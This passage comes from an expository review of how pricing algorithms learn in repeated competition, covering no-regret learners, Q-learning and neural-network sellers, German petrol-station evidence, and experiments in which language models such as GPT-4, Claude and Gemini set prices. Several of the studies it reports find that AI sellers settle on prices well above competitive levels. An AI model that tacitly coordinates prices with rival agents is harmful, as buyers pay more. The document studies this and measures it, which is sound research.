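The proof eliminates prices from the highest down. Charging the highest price that a rival uses is never a seller's best choice, so the price of 1 comes to earn less overall than a lower price, and both sellers nearly stop using it. The next price down is then the highest in use, but it earns less overall than a lower price only once newer periods outweigh the old ones in which the rival still charged 1. The proof allows each step to take k³ times as long as all the earlier steps combined, and repeating this for k prices gives a time bound of $k^{3k}$.

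With 20 prices, $k^{3k}$ is about 10⁷⁸, and the bound is shorter than the horizon T only if T exceeds 10¹⁵⁶. The bound therefore establishes convergence but gives no useful estimate of how long it takes.

A simple case suggests how loose it is. Suppose every seller always charges the price that would have earned the most, on average, against its rivals' past prices, and keeps its current price if there is a tie. This rule is an extreme case of a mean-based algorithm, but it is not a no-regret algorithm. There are 20 possible prices, and all the sellers start at 1.

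| Sellers | Periods before the price reaches 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 826 |
| 3 | 197 |
| 10 | 83 |
| 100 | 65 |

Prices fall faster with more sellers because a seller that shares the market with many others gains more by undercutting them. With two sellers, the price is 0.15 for 551 of the 826 periods because a cut to 0.10 gains little. Sellers that randomise, or that see only their own profits, would presumably take longer.

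*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) proves a more general result, that mean-based play converges to the correlated rationalizable set for any number of sellers, including those with bandit feedback. This set contains the prices that remain after repeatedly discarding every price that is not a best response to any probability distribution over rivals' remaining prices. In Bertrand's market this process removes prices from the top, and with linear demand it narrows the range from both ends, as in the supermodular argument for best responses.

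In symmetric markets with Bertrand, linear or logit demand, each seller is left with only one price or two neighbouring prices, at or next to the Nash price. The theorem allows for random noise in profits and for sellers entering at different times. It gives no rate of convergence, and Bichler and colleagues describe the speed as unknown.

### Simulated bandit learners

Bichler and colleagues also simulated duopolies with 21 possible prices, using all three demand models and both equal and unequal sellers. They ran each experiment ten times for 250,000 periods per run, or 28 years at one period an hour. In a linear market with a Nash price of 0.40 and a joint-profit price of 0.80, multiplicative weights settled near the Nash price within a few periods. A mean-based version of Exp3, which learns only from its own profits, took noticeably longer.

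The mean-based version of Exp3 reduces its random testing so slowly that Bichler and colleagues consider it impractical. Their main comparison therefore uses four algorithms outside the theorem:

- Exp3 with a fixed rate of random testing.
- ε-greedy, which charges the best price so far except in a small share of periods, when it picks at random.
- Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess of each price's profit from its current beliefs and charges the price with the highest guess.
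- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to the average profit of rarely tried prices and charges the price with the highest total.

Nearly all pairings ended close to the Nash prices. The clear exception was UCB against itself, which often produced high prices, though results varied widely between runs. UCB against ε-greedy ended only slightly above the Nash prices.

UCB makes almost no random choices, so two copies tend to test the same prices at the same time. Hansen, Misra and Pai found in 2021 that the copies then rarely collect data on what they would gain by undercutting each other. This is the same problem of correlated price tests, even though UCB fits no demand curve. In experiments with two to ten sellers, the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. Two sellers that use the same UCB software are therefore a greater concern than a large market or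 one with varied programs.

### A rival that does not respond

These results require every seller to be learning. Only one seller learns in the case that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues called collusion and Hartline did not, and prices stay high even though that seller has no regret.

Suppose the rival in Bertrand's market draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 every period. The learner wins at price x with probability 1 − x, so it earns x(1 − x) on average, which is highest at x = 0.5. It learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 per period on average. The rival wins whenever it draws a price below 0.5, and earns 0.125 per period on average. Buyers therefore pay 0.375 on average, although the Nash price is close to zero.

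The rival can earn more with a price distribution that makes many prices almost equally profitable for the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best such distribution for up to 200 possible prices and found that each seller earns about 1/e, or 0.37, with an average price of about 0.74. With 100 possible prices, the learner earns about the same profit at any price from 0.36 to 0.98. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes the learner choose 0.98, which is best for the rival.

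The rival has high regret, because it could have earned 0.97 against the learner's past price of 0.98 by always charging 0.97. But switching to 0.97 would be a mistake, since the learner would respond by cutting its own price. When the learner has no swap regret, no algorithm would earn the rival much more than its fixed distribution does. This is why the convergence result of Hartline, Long and Zhang requires both sellers to have low swap regret.

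Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if a no-regret learner's rival earns at least as much as it would by setting prices uniformly at random, prices stay high and the learner also profits. If the rival earns c per period, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of periods. Because the learner has no regret, it earns at least as much as it would have by charging c/2 throughout, which is at least c²/8 per period. They obtain similar results for logit demand when buyers are sensitive enough to price.

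These results concern two sellers. If a second learner joined Bertrand's market and both learners had low swap regret, the high prices should disappear, because the learners would undercut each other whatever the unresponsive seller did.

Hartline points out that a seller that manipulates the market in this way can look the same to a regulator as one that never optimised its prices. He concludes that regulation would have to cover both to keep prices competitive.

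### Learning from one profit figure at a time

The guarantees so far either lack a rate or allow occasional large departures. For a rate that applies to the latest prices under bandit feedback, researchers assume that the game is strongly monotone. Let $v_i(p)$ be the slope of seller i's profit with respect to its own price. The game is strongly monotone if, for some κ > 0 and positive weights $\lambda_i$,

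$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i' - p_i)\bigl(v_i(p') - v_i(p)\bigr) \le -\kappa \sum_i (p_i' - p_i)^2$$

for any two sets of prices p and p′. In the worked duopoly, raising both prices by 1 lowers each slope by 1.2. This is the smallest such effect for any combination of price changes, so κ is 1.2. For n identical sellers of substitutes with linear demand, κ is 2b times 1 minus the contraction factor, so the condition holds exactly when best responses contract. Linear Cournot competition meets it for every n.

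*Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for strongly monotone games. Each seller keeps a central price and randomly charges slightly more or less. It then estimates the slope of its profit with respect to price by dividing that period's profit by the size of the price change, and makes the result negative if it charged less.

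Suppose A's central price is 8 and B charges 8. If A charges 8.5, it earns 84.15 and estimates the slope as +168.3. If it charges 7.5, it earns 81.75 and estimates −163.5. The two estimates average to the true slope, 2.4, but each is far from it. Larger test changes reduce this noise but move the price further from the centre. In Lin and colleagues' algorithm, the changes shrink roughly like $T^{-1/4}$, and a penalty keeps prices inside the permitted range.

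If all sellers use this algorithm, the expected total squared distance from the Nash prices in period T is at most of order

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}} ,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate fell like $T^{-1/3}$. Halving the typical price error now takes 16 times as many periods, as it does for *LEGO*'s sellers when they must learn their own price sensitivity, compared with 64 at the earlier rate. For games that are monotone but not strongly so (κ = 0), Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, prove a slower rate of $T^{-1/4}$.

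In Lin and colleagues' formula, n is the total number of quantities that all players choose. It equals the number of sellers if each sets one price, but it is 50 if ten sellers each price five products. Lin and colleagues also treat other sums over players as constants. If these sums grow in proportion to the number of sellers, the proof's upper bound on the total error grows like n³. Dong and colleagues keep the number of players separate from the number of choices each one makes, and their upper bound then grows like n².

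The number of periods needed to reach a fixed average error per seller could therefore grow like n⁴ under the first bound and n² under the second, whereas the headline formula suggests no growth. The matching lower bound comes from a problem in which a single decision-maker chooses n numbers at once. It shows that no bandit algorithm can improve on 1/√T, but it doesn't establish how the time grows with the number of separate sellers. For linear demand, the regret argument gives an average error over time that doesn't depend on n, so some of this growth may come from the proofs.

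Lin and colleagues' simulations don't settle the question either. They ran Cournot markets with 10 to 100 sellers for 1,000 periods, and the error didn't rise consistently with the number of sellers. But in 15 of the 16 markets, the parameters imply that every seller produces at full capacity in equilibrium, so sellers only had to learn to produce as much as possible. In the remaining market, where some sellers produce less, the error was 2.2% for the older algorithm and 11% for the new one. The older algorithm came closer to equilibrium in nine of the 16 markets, despite its slower theoretical rate.

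### The worst case over all games

Without a condition such as strong monotonicity, the time needed to reach equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. In *How Long to Equilibrium?*, Hart and Mansour study uncoupled procedures, in which each player initially knows only its own payoff function. Nearly every pricing algorithm fits this description, since sellers rarely know one another's profits. Hart and Mansour prove that the number of bits players must communicate to reach a Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, can grow exponentially with the number of players.

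The argument treats actions as messages. A player with two actions reveals at most one bit per period, so n players together reveal at most n bits per period. If some procedure reached equilibrium quickly in every game, the players could always find an equilibrium by exchanging few bits. To prove that no such procedure exists, it is therefore enough to construct games in which finding an equilibrium requires exchanging many bits.

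The following construction shows how this can happen for pure equilibria. Each of n players has two actions, and n − 4 of the players earn the same whatever they do. Those players' actions form $2^{n-4}$ combinations, and two private lists mark each combination as accepted or rejected. Two of the remaining players know the first list. When the current combination is rejected on that list, they play matching pennies, in which one player wins if their actions match and the other wins if they differ. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because the loser always wants to switch. When the combination is accepted, both players are content with any action. The last two players know the second list, which determines their payoffs in the same way.

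A pure equilibrium then exists only at a combination that both lists accept. A standard result in communication theory is that checking whether two private lists share an accepted entry can take a number of bits proportional to the length of the lists. With 30 players, each list has about 67 million entries and the players reveal at most 30 bits per period, so the search can take on the order of two million periods, and each additional player nearly doubles that time.

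Approximate Nash equilibria are also hard to reach. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) extends the lower bounds on communication to equilibria within a fixed margin of error, and *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* explains that the communication needed matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the number of periods the best uncoupled procedure takes. Correlated equilibria are much easier to reach. Hart and Mansour show that the communication needed to reach one grows only polynomially with the number of players, and *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) notes that ordinary no-regret learning quickly finds approximate correlated equilibria.

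The lower bound doesn't apply to price games with a contraction, because it depends on payoff tables with exponentially many unrelated entries. With linear demand, n + 1 numbers and a unit cost describe a seller's profit function, and sellers need to share only their posted prices. Under own-price dominance, ten rounds of best responses cut the error a thousandfold. With 30 sellers and 20 bits per price, those rounds take about 6,000 bits of communication.

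## Reinforcement learners that remember past prices

A no-regret seller keeps one score for each price it can charge. A seller can instead keep a separate set of these scores for every combination of prices that it and its rivals might have charged in the previous period. It can then learn that a price cut raises its profit now but leads to lower prices later, and two sellers that learn this may settle on prices far above the Nash price. These sellers also have many more scores to learn, and each additional seller multiplies that number.

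### Q-learning

Reinforcement learning programs learn by trial and error which actions earn the most over time. Most pricing simulations of this kind use Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker. Let s be the list of prices that all sellers charged last period. A seller keeps a table of values Q(s, p), each of which estimates its discounted present and future profits if it charges p now and the best prices it knows afterwards. When it charges p, earns π and observes the new prices s′, it changes one cell of the table:

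$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right] .$$

The learning rate α is the weight on the new observation, and δ is the weight on next period's profit. In most periods the seller charges the price with the highest value for the current s. With probability ε it picks a price at random, and ε shrinks towards zero over time.

In the worked duopoly, suppose A and B both charge 20 and δ is 0.95. Earning 160 in every period is worth 3,200. A can earn 196 by cutting its price to 14 for one period, which would pay if B kept charging 20. But suppose that after a cut both sellers charge 10 for one period and then return to 20. The cut is then worth 196 + 0.95 × 100 + 0.95² × 3,200, or 3,179. Once A has tried both prices often enough, its table has about 3,179 in the cell for 14 and 3,200 in the cell for 20, so A keeps its price at 20. If B's price did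 not depend on A's last price, A would learn to undercut.

Nobody programs B to respond this way, so B has to learn the response through its own table. Q-learning reliably finds the best policy in an environment that doesn't change. But here each seller's environment includes other sellers that are still learning, and no general theorem guarantees that they will settle.

### How the table grows

With 15 possible prices, n sellers can produce 15ⁿ combinations of past prices. Each seller's table needs 15 cells for every combination, or 15ⁿ⁺¹ in total. If all sellers chose prices at random, visiting each cell 20 times on average would take the following numbers of periods.

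| Sellers | Cells in each table | Periods for 20 visits per cell | Years at one period an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 67,500 | 8 |
| 3 | 50,625 | about 1 million | 116 |
| 4 | 759,375 | about 15 million | 1,730 |
| 10 | 8.6 trillion | 173 trillion | 20 billion |

Frick points out that sellers can't learn to collude against a rival that prices at random, because such a rival never punishes anything. Besides trying random prices, sellers need long stretches in which both mostly charge the prices they estimate to be best, which is why simulated pairs take around a million periods instead of 67,500.

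### Experiments with two, three and four sellers

The best-known experiments are in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers with a unit cost of 1 and logit demand chose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The Nash price was 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was 1.93. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate.

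Nearly all sessions met the 100,000-period test for convergence. They did so after about 400,000 periods when random pricing faded quickly and after several million when it faded slowly. The sellers settle only when random pricing has almost stopped, so the convergence time depends largely on how quickly the experimenter makes it fade.

The learners did not settle at the Nash price. Their average profit gain, which is 0% at Nash and 100% at the joint maximum, was between 70% and 90%. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 85%. There, 64% of sessions ended with constant prices, 24% alternated between two price combinations, and 12% went through longer cycles.

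Both memory and patience raised profits. Sellers without memory earned only slightly more than Nash profits. When sellers had memory but the discount factor δ was cut to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could arise because the exact Nash price was not among the 15 permitted prices.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took sellers whose pricing had settled and forced one to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller typically responded by cutting to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

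With three sellers the profit gain fell to 64%, and with four to 56%. Part of the decline probably reflects less practice, because Calvano and colleagues let random pricing fade at the same rate in every market. If ε falls as $e^{-\beta t}$, a cell receives a purely random visit only when all n sellers priced at random last period and the table's owner does so again now. The expected number of such visits is therefore about

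$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\,\beta\,15^{\,n+1}} .$$

At their β of 0.000004, this is about 25 visits with two sellers, 1.2 with three and 0.07 with four. When they slowed the fading to partly offset the difference, the gain with three sellers rose to about 75%.

For each cell to get as many random visits as it does with two sellers, random pricing would have to fade 20 times more slowly with three sellers and 375 times more slowly with four. Since sellers settle only when random pricing ends, a million periods with two sellers would become roughly 20 million with three and 375 million with four. But the four sellers reached a gain of 56% even though they visited fewer than one cell in ten through random pricing, so sellers evidently don't have to learn the whole table to keep prices high.

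A changing number of sellers disrupted collusion more than a fixed larger number did. When one seller entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, the profit gain dropped below 60%. Both sellers' prices were best responses to each other's strategies in fewer than 10% of sessions, compared with about half in the basic duopoly.

### Do the sellers really punish price cuts?

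Prices can also stay high because sellers have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), whose Q-learners set quantities in Cournot's model. Those sellers produced less than the Nash quantity, but the shortfall was largest when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such sellers can't be deterring each other from producing more.

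Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, raise the same doubt about Calvano and colleagues' sellers. They trained 1,024 pairs in nearly the same market for two million periods each, then switched learning off. On their index, where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the price that maximizes joint profit, prices averaged 0.67. With logit demand, a constant common price at that level gives a profit gain of about 86%, so the two studies' outcomes agree. Both studies also find that a forced one-period price cut lowers the rival's price and is unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

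However, when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to raise its price, the rival's price also fell in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices went back to the same resting point or cycle from all 225 possible combinations, so they would have returned after any disturbance. The sellers also responded badly to real punishment for undercutting. When the researchers matched them with a program that charges a high price until someone undercuts it and then charges the Nash price forever, 77% undercut it within four periods.

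Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the most profitable plan against each seller's fixed strategy. This plan takes account of the rival's response in every later period, rather than cutting the price once and returning to the old strategy. It raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were already using their most profitable strategy against each other in only one pair. The sellers had stopped experimenting without trying the more profitable plans.

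This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that half their sessions ended in mutual best responses. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference mainly to the two studies checking different deviations. Training also matters somewhat, since the available gain was 10.4% when they trained five pairs until the pairs met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule.

Calvano and colleagues argue that the return is not purely mechanical. After a small forced cut, both sellers first cut their prices further and only then raised them, which would be odd for a system that simply drifts back to rest. But a table can contain any response to any combination of prices, including one that lowers prices before raising them. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) constructs strategies that produce the same fall and recovery without being collusive. The price pattern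 after a single cut is therefore weak evidence of deterrence, and calculating the best plan is a better test.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that any number of sellers can get stuck at a high price because they have never tried undercutting it. If every cell starts at zero, there is a positive probability that all sellers charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase and stay there when experiments end. The same argument works for the competitive price, so which of the two they settle on depends on chance. All prices look equally good in the first period, so with 15 prices the probability that all sellers charge a given high price throughout is at most 1 in 225 for two sellers and 1 in 577 billion for ten. Other paths can also lead to high prices, so the overall probability may be higher.

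Chica and colleagues also show that some learned tables contain punishments that make high prices an equilibrium of the repeated game. Sellers that charge a high price whatever happens are in equilibrium only if that price is a Nash price.

The number of price levels matters as well as the number of sellers. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso refined the price grid from 15 levels to 100 without adding training, their index fell from 0.64 to 0.24. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 levels. The two studies use different measures, but an index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of about 37%, so this explains only part of the disagreement. Differences in training probably explain the rest. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) found that Q-learners that take turns setting prices reach collusive equilibria when there are few price levels and increasingly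 end in cycles above the competitive price when there are more.

### Neural networks in place of tables

Frick's sellers use soft actor-critic, which replaces the Q-table with two neural networks. The critic estimates the value of any price given any past prices. The actor turns the past prices into a bell curve from which the seller draws its next price. The curve can be narrow where the best price is clear and wide where it is uncertain. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, so the seller doesn't have to encounter each one. With n sellers, the networks take in n past prices, whereas a Q-table needs 15ⁿ rows.

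Frick simulated 100 duopolies in Calvano and colleagues' market. Prices first fell towards the Nash level and then rose. After 50,000 periods, about a twentieth of the time Q-learners need, the profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%. Sellers that drew prices uniformly at random would have had a profit gain of about 40%, so collusion cannot be inferred from the profits alone.

Frick therefore forced each seller in turn to cut its price to its best response for one period. The cut was not profitable in 36% of these tests, and Frick describes the high prices in those cases as mutual best responses. The test does not establish that, because it rules out only one kind of deviation. The share of unprofitable cuts is also a noisy measure of progress. It was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near Nash and sellers had little to gain from cutting them, and 29% after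 30,000.

Two further checks support Frick's reading. When a price cut was profitable, the gain was usually a few hundredths of a percent or less. Of the unprofitable cuts, 83% remained unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best long-run plan against Q-learners, but nobody has yet done so against these sellers.

In the runs where cutting the price was unprofitable, the rival cut its own price for one period, and then both sellers raised their prices back up together. Frick mapped all of one pair's responses and found two price levels at which the pair could settle. Prices returned to the higher level after a small cut but settled at the lower one, close to the Nash equilibrium, after a large cut.

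Frick also simulated larger markets. Three sellers took about as long as two, with an average profit gain of about 25%, and price cuts were unprofitable in 30% of cases. With four sellers the gain was lower still, and a sizeable share of cuts became unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods, or 11 years at one period an hour. The time roughly doubled between two and four sellers, while a Q-table would have grown 225-fold. Three market sizes are too few to establish a growth rate, but they suggest that the rapid growth in learning time comes from the table rather than the market.

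Other neural-network methods give different results in the same kind of market:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves its pricing rule using only data from its current version, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods in Frick's simulations. It did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival could have undercut it without consequence.
- Deep Q-learning replaces the Q-table with a network. According to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), it seems to learn to collude faster than the table version but ends with lower profits. When matched against a table-based seller, it exploited that seller instead of colluding with it.

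*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that networks trained on stored experience, such as those in deep Q-learning, can abruptly lose what they have learned. Frick saw a related problem in sellers that had learned to punish price cuts, which tended to stop doing so once their stored experience consisted entirely of identical periods.

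Some sellers that use deep reinforcement learning end up close to Nash equilibrium. Liu (2022), in *Approximate Nash Equilibrium Learning for n-Player Markov Games in Dynamic Pricing*, simulated markets with three and five sellers, where demand depended partly on the previous period's average price. Average rewards settled close to the Nash range within 40 episodes of up to 30 periods each. But these sellers shared one network and saw one another's rewards, and in each period the program searched for a set of strategies from which no seller would gain by deviating. The result therefore doesn't show how quickly independent competitors would approach equilibrium.

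### Does learning take too long to matter?

Den Boer and colleagues studied Q-learning with only two prices, which let them work out exactly which strategies are collusive equilibria. Sellers reached those equilibria extremely slowly and often not at all, and many of the high prices arose without such an equilibrium. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that Q-learners can reach these equilibria only on time scales irrelevant to a seller's objective. With δ at 0.95, a seller gives profit 100 periods ahead a weight of 0.6%, so higher profits after a million periods have almost no weight. The paper also objects that the sellers must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, and that this much coordination would itself suggest a cartel.

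Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is a problem, but say that profits begin to rise long before the sellers settle. They also suggest that companies could train their programs in simulated markets first. To test this, they matched trained sellers with new partners and let them keep learning without random pricing. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched partners with learning turned off, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Training in advance therefore shortens the process, but sellers must still adapt to each new rival at real prices.

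Another objection is that the outcome depends on how the programs learn. Abada and Lambin argue that seemingly collusive prices come from too little exploration (random pricing). *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports simulations in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. Calvano and colleagues found that profits tended to be highest with extensive exploration but eventually fell when there was too much. More exploration therefore reliably lowers prices only when there is a great deal of it.

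Changing which prices' values sellers update has a clearer effect. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fall to the competitive level if sellers update the value of every price in each period, using the profit that price would have earned, instead of updating only the value of the price they charged. Sellers also learn much faster this way. Frick replies that sellers need economic knowledge to calculate those profits, and that actor-critic methods learn quickly without it.

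Sellers may not want the method that reaches Nash fastest, though, even when they cannot avoid reaching it. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two sellers without memory that choose between a high and a low price and are certain to end at the low one, which is the Nash equilibrium. If a seller moves to the low price sooner, its rival may do so too, which shortens the profitable transition. In one example, where the rival's learning rate is 1, a seller earns the most with a rate of about 0.91.

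How much of this applies to real markets is uncertain, since the survey finds little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices.

### German petrol stations

Frick's *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises the main field evidence, a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Pricing algorithms became widely available to the stations in 2017. Average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted them, but did not change significantly when a station adopted one alone. This is consistent with the increase depending on how the programs interact, and not just on one station pricing more skilfully.

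The margins took a couple of years to rise, and prices changed about once an hour, so the stations had roughly 17,500 periods in which to learn. Drivers choose mainly among nearby stations, so the relevant number of sellers is probably small, and simulated sellers sustain the highest prices when there are few of them. But the simulated sellers that learn to punish price cuts learn too slowly to match this timing. Frick's sellers would need nearly six years with one local rival and 11 years with three, and Q-learners would need more than a century with one. PPO would need only seven months, but it doesn't punish price cuts.

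The stations' programs may have learned from past data before setting any prices, or used another method. In Baek and colleagues' study, for example, sellers left rivals' prices out of their demand estimates, which led them to raise prices together within 50 pricing periods without punishing anyone. Frick also notes that people took a similar time, a couple of years, to coordinate petrol prices in a study by Byrne and de Roos. Frick leaves open whether trial-and-error learning by software explains the German margins.

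## Language models as price-setters

A large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) starts with a good deal of information about pricing from its training text, unlike a Q-learner. Sellers that use one often settle on a price within tens or hundreds of periods. If they set one price an hour, 200 periods take just over eight days. Most settle above the Nash price, but some come close to it, depending on the model, its instructions and the data it receives.

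### How a language model sets a price

Most of the experiments follow a design that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) introduced in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. In each period, a program sends the model a prompt, which is a block of text containing:

- the goal of maximising long-run profit
- the unit cost and a limit on the price
- a record of the last 100 periods, with every seller's price and the seller's own sales and profit
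- the plans and insights that the model wrote down in the previous period
- instructions to explain its reasoning, write new notes and name a price.

The prompt leaves out the demand curve and the fact that the rival is a program. The sellers can communicate only through their prices. Once both have set a price, the simulation calculates sales and profits and adds them to the record.

The language model itself never changes, so everything a seller has learned about its market is in the record and the notes.

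Language models can usually work out a Nash price when they know the demand curve. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a duopoly's demand formula to an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 88 of its 100 answers were within 5% of the Nash price. When the formula was hidden, the same model had to search for the best price, and as a monopolist it took 224 periods to settle within 1% of it.

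### The first duopolies

Fish and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in Calvano and colleagues' logit duopoly, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 1.93. They tried two wordings of the goal, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. In the first, they warned against actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they pointed out that a seller usually sells more by pricing below a competitor.

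Over the last 50 periods, prices averaged 1.69 under the second wording, about halfway between the two benchmarks. Under the first wording, prices were higher, sometimes above the joint-profit price, and profits came close to the joint maximum. When the two sellers used different wordings, the one with the second wording charged less and earned more. Fish and colleagues say prices rose quickly but don't report how long they took to settle.

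### Four sellers and four models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market for 200 periods. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. The prompt was a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first wording, with a 20-period record and notes of at most 40 words each.

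Lee ran 11 markets 20 times each. In four, all the sellers used the same model, in six, they were split evenly between two models, and in the remaining one, each seller used a different model. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods. The price position, like the profit gain, is 0% at the Nash level and 100% at the joint-profit level. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

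| Models in the market | Average price | Price position | Profit gain | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.29 | 133% | 72% | 19 |
| Claude | 1.91 | 80% | 79% | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 24% | 14 |
| GPT | 2.62 | 178% | −15% | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 103% | 92% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 68% | 73% | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 32% | 33% | 16 |
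| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 101% | 35% | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | 30% | −4% | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 30% | −11% | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 11% | 2% | 5 |

The four GPT sellers earned less than the Nash profit because their prices were too high. In 14 of 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most buyers buy nothing. The DeepSeek average combines two outcomes. Half the runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the others ended higher, some above 2.

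Lee gives no average settling time, but most runs that settled did so within about 30 periods, and Claude sellers took only 10 to 15. The final price depended heavily on the sellers' opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 periods, then barely changed them. Markets with Gemini sellers started with higher prices and generally ended with higher prices.

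In the markets split between two models, the sellers that kept prices high did not earn the most. DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage equal to 28% of the gap between the Nash profit and the joint-profit maximum. Lee reports the same order for the market with all four models, but in the figures for that market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

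Mixing models had no consistent effect on profits. Adding Gemini sellers to a DeepSeek market raised profits, while adding Claude sellers to a GPT market left profits far below those of an all-Claude market. With only 20 runs per market, no effect for an individual pair of models is statistically significant after Lee corrects for testing several markets. The evidence is stronger for the low profits in the market with all four models.

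### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers in the logit market and did ten runs for each number. All sellers used the same DeepSeek model and were instructed in the prompt to weight next period's profit at 0.95. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods.

The study compares every price with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. But the Nash price falls as the number of sellers grows, so the table uses a separate benchmark for each market size, calculated from the logit formula.

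| Sellers | Final price | Nash price | Joint-profit price | Price position | Periods until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 73% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% | Not settled by 1,000 |

Keppo and colleagues report that with five sellers, prices ended only 3% above the competitive price. But those prices were 15% above the Nash price for five sellers. Even the 15% figure is probably too low, because for runs that didn't settle, they recorded the lowest price in the market rather than the average.

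Three sellers reached the joint-profit price almost exactly. This may be a coincidence, because 2.00 is also a round number, and the opening prices in Lee's experiment suggest that some models favour round numbers.

The last 100 periods of each settled run only confirm that prices have stopped diverging, so prices came together after about 95 periods with two sellers, 108 with three and 442 with four. Part of this growth comes from the test itself, because one stray price from any seller restarts the 100-period count. If each seller strayed in 1 period out of 200, independently of the others, passing the test would take 173 periods on average with two sellers, 324 with four and 455 with five. The jump from three to four sellers is larger than this effect would explain, but ten runs at each of four market sizes are too few to establish a growth rate.

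Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found no steady decline in prices as sellers were added. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to set prices in Bertrand's market, with a unit cost of 0.10 and a highest possible price of 0.36. With two sellers, the average price over five runs was about 0.32. With three, prices repeatedly fell towards cost and jumped back up, averaging 0.26 over the last 100 periods. With four, all the sellers charged 0.36 from period 74 onwards. Three and four sellers were tested in only one run each, so these differences could be due to chance.

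The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the number of sellers. The price position ranged from 24% to 178% across models in Lee's markets with four identical sellers, and from 26% to 100% across different numbers of sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment.

### Instructions and data that lead to Nash prices

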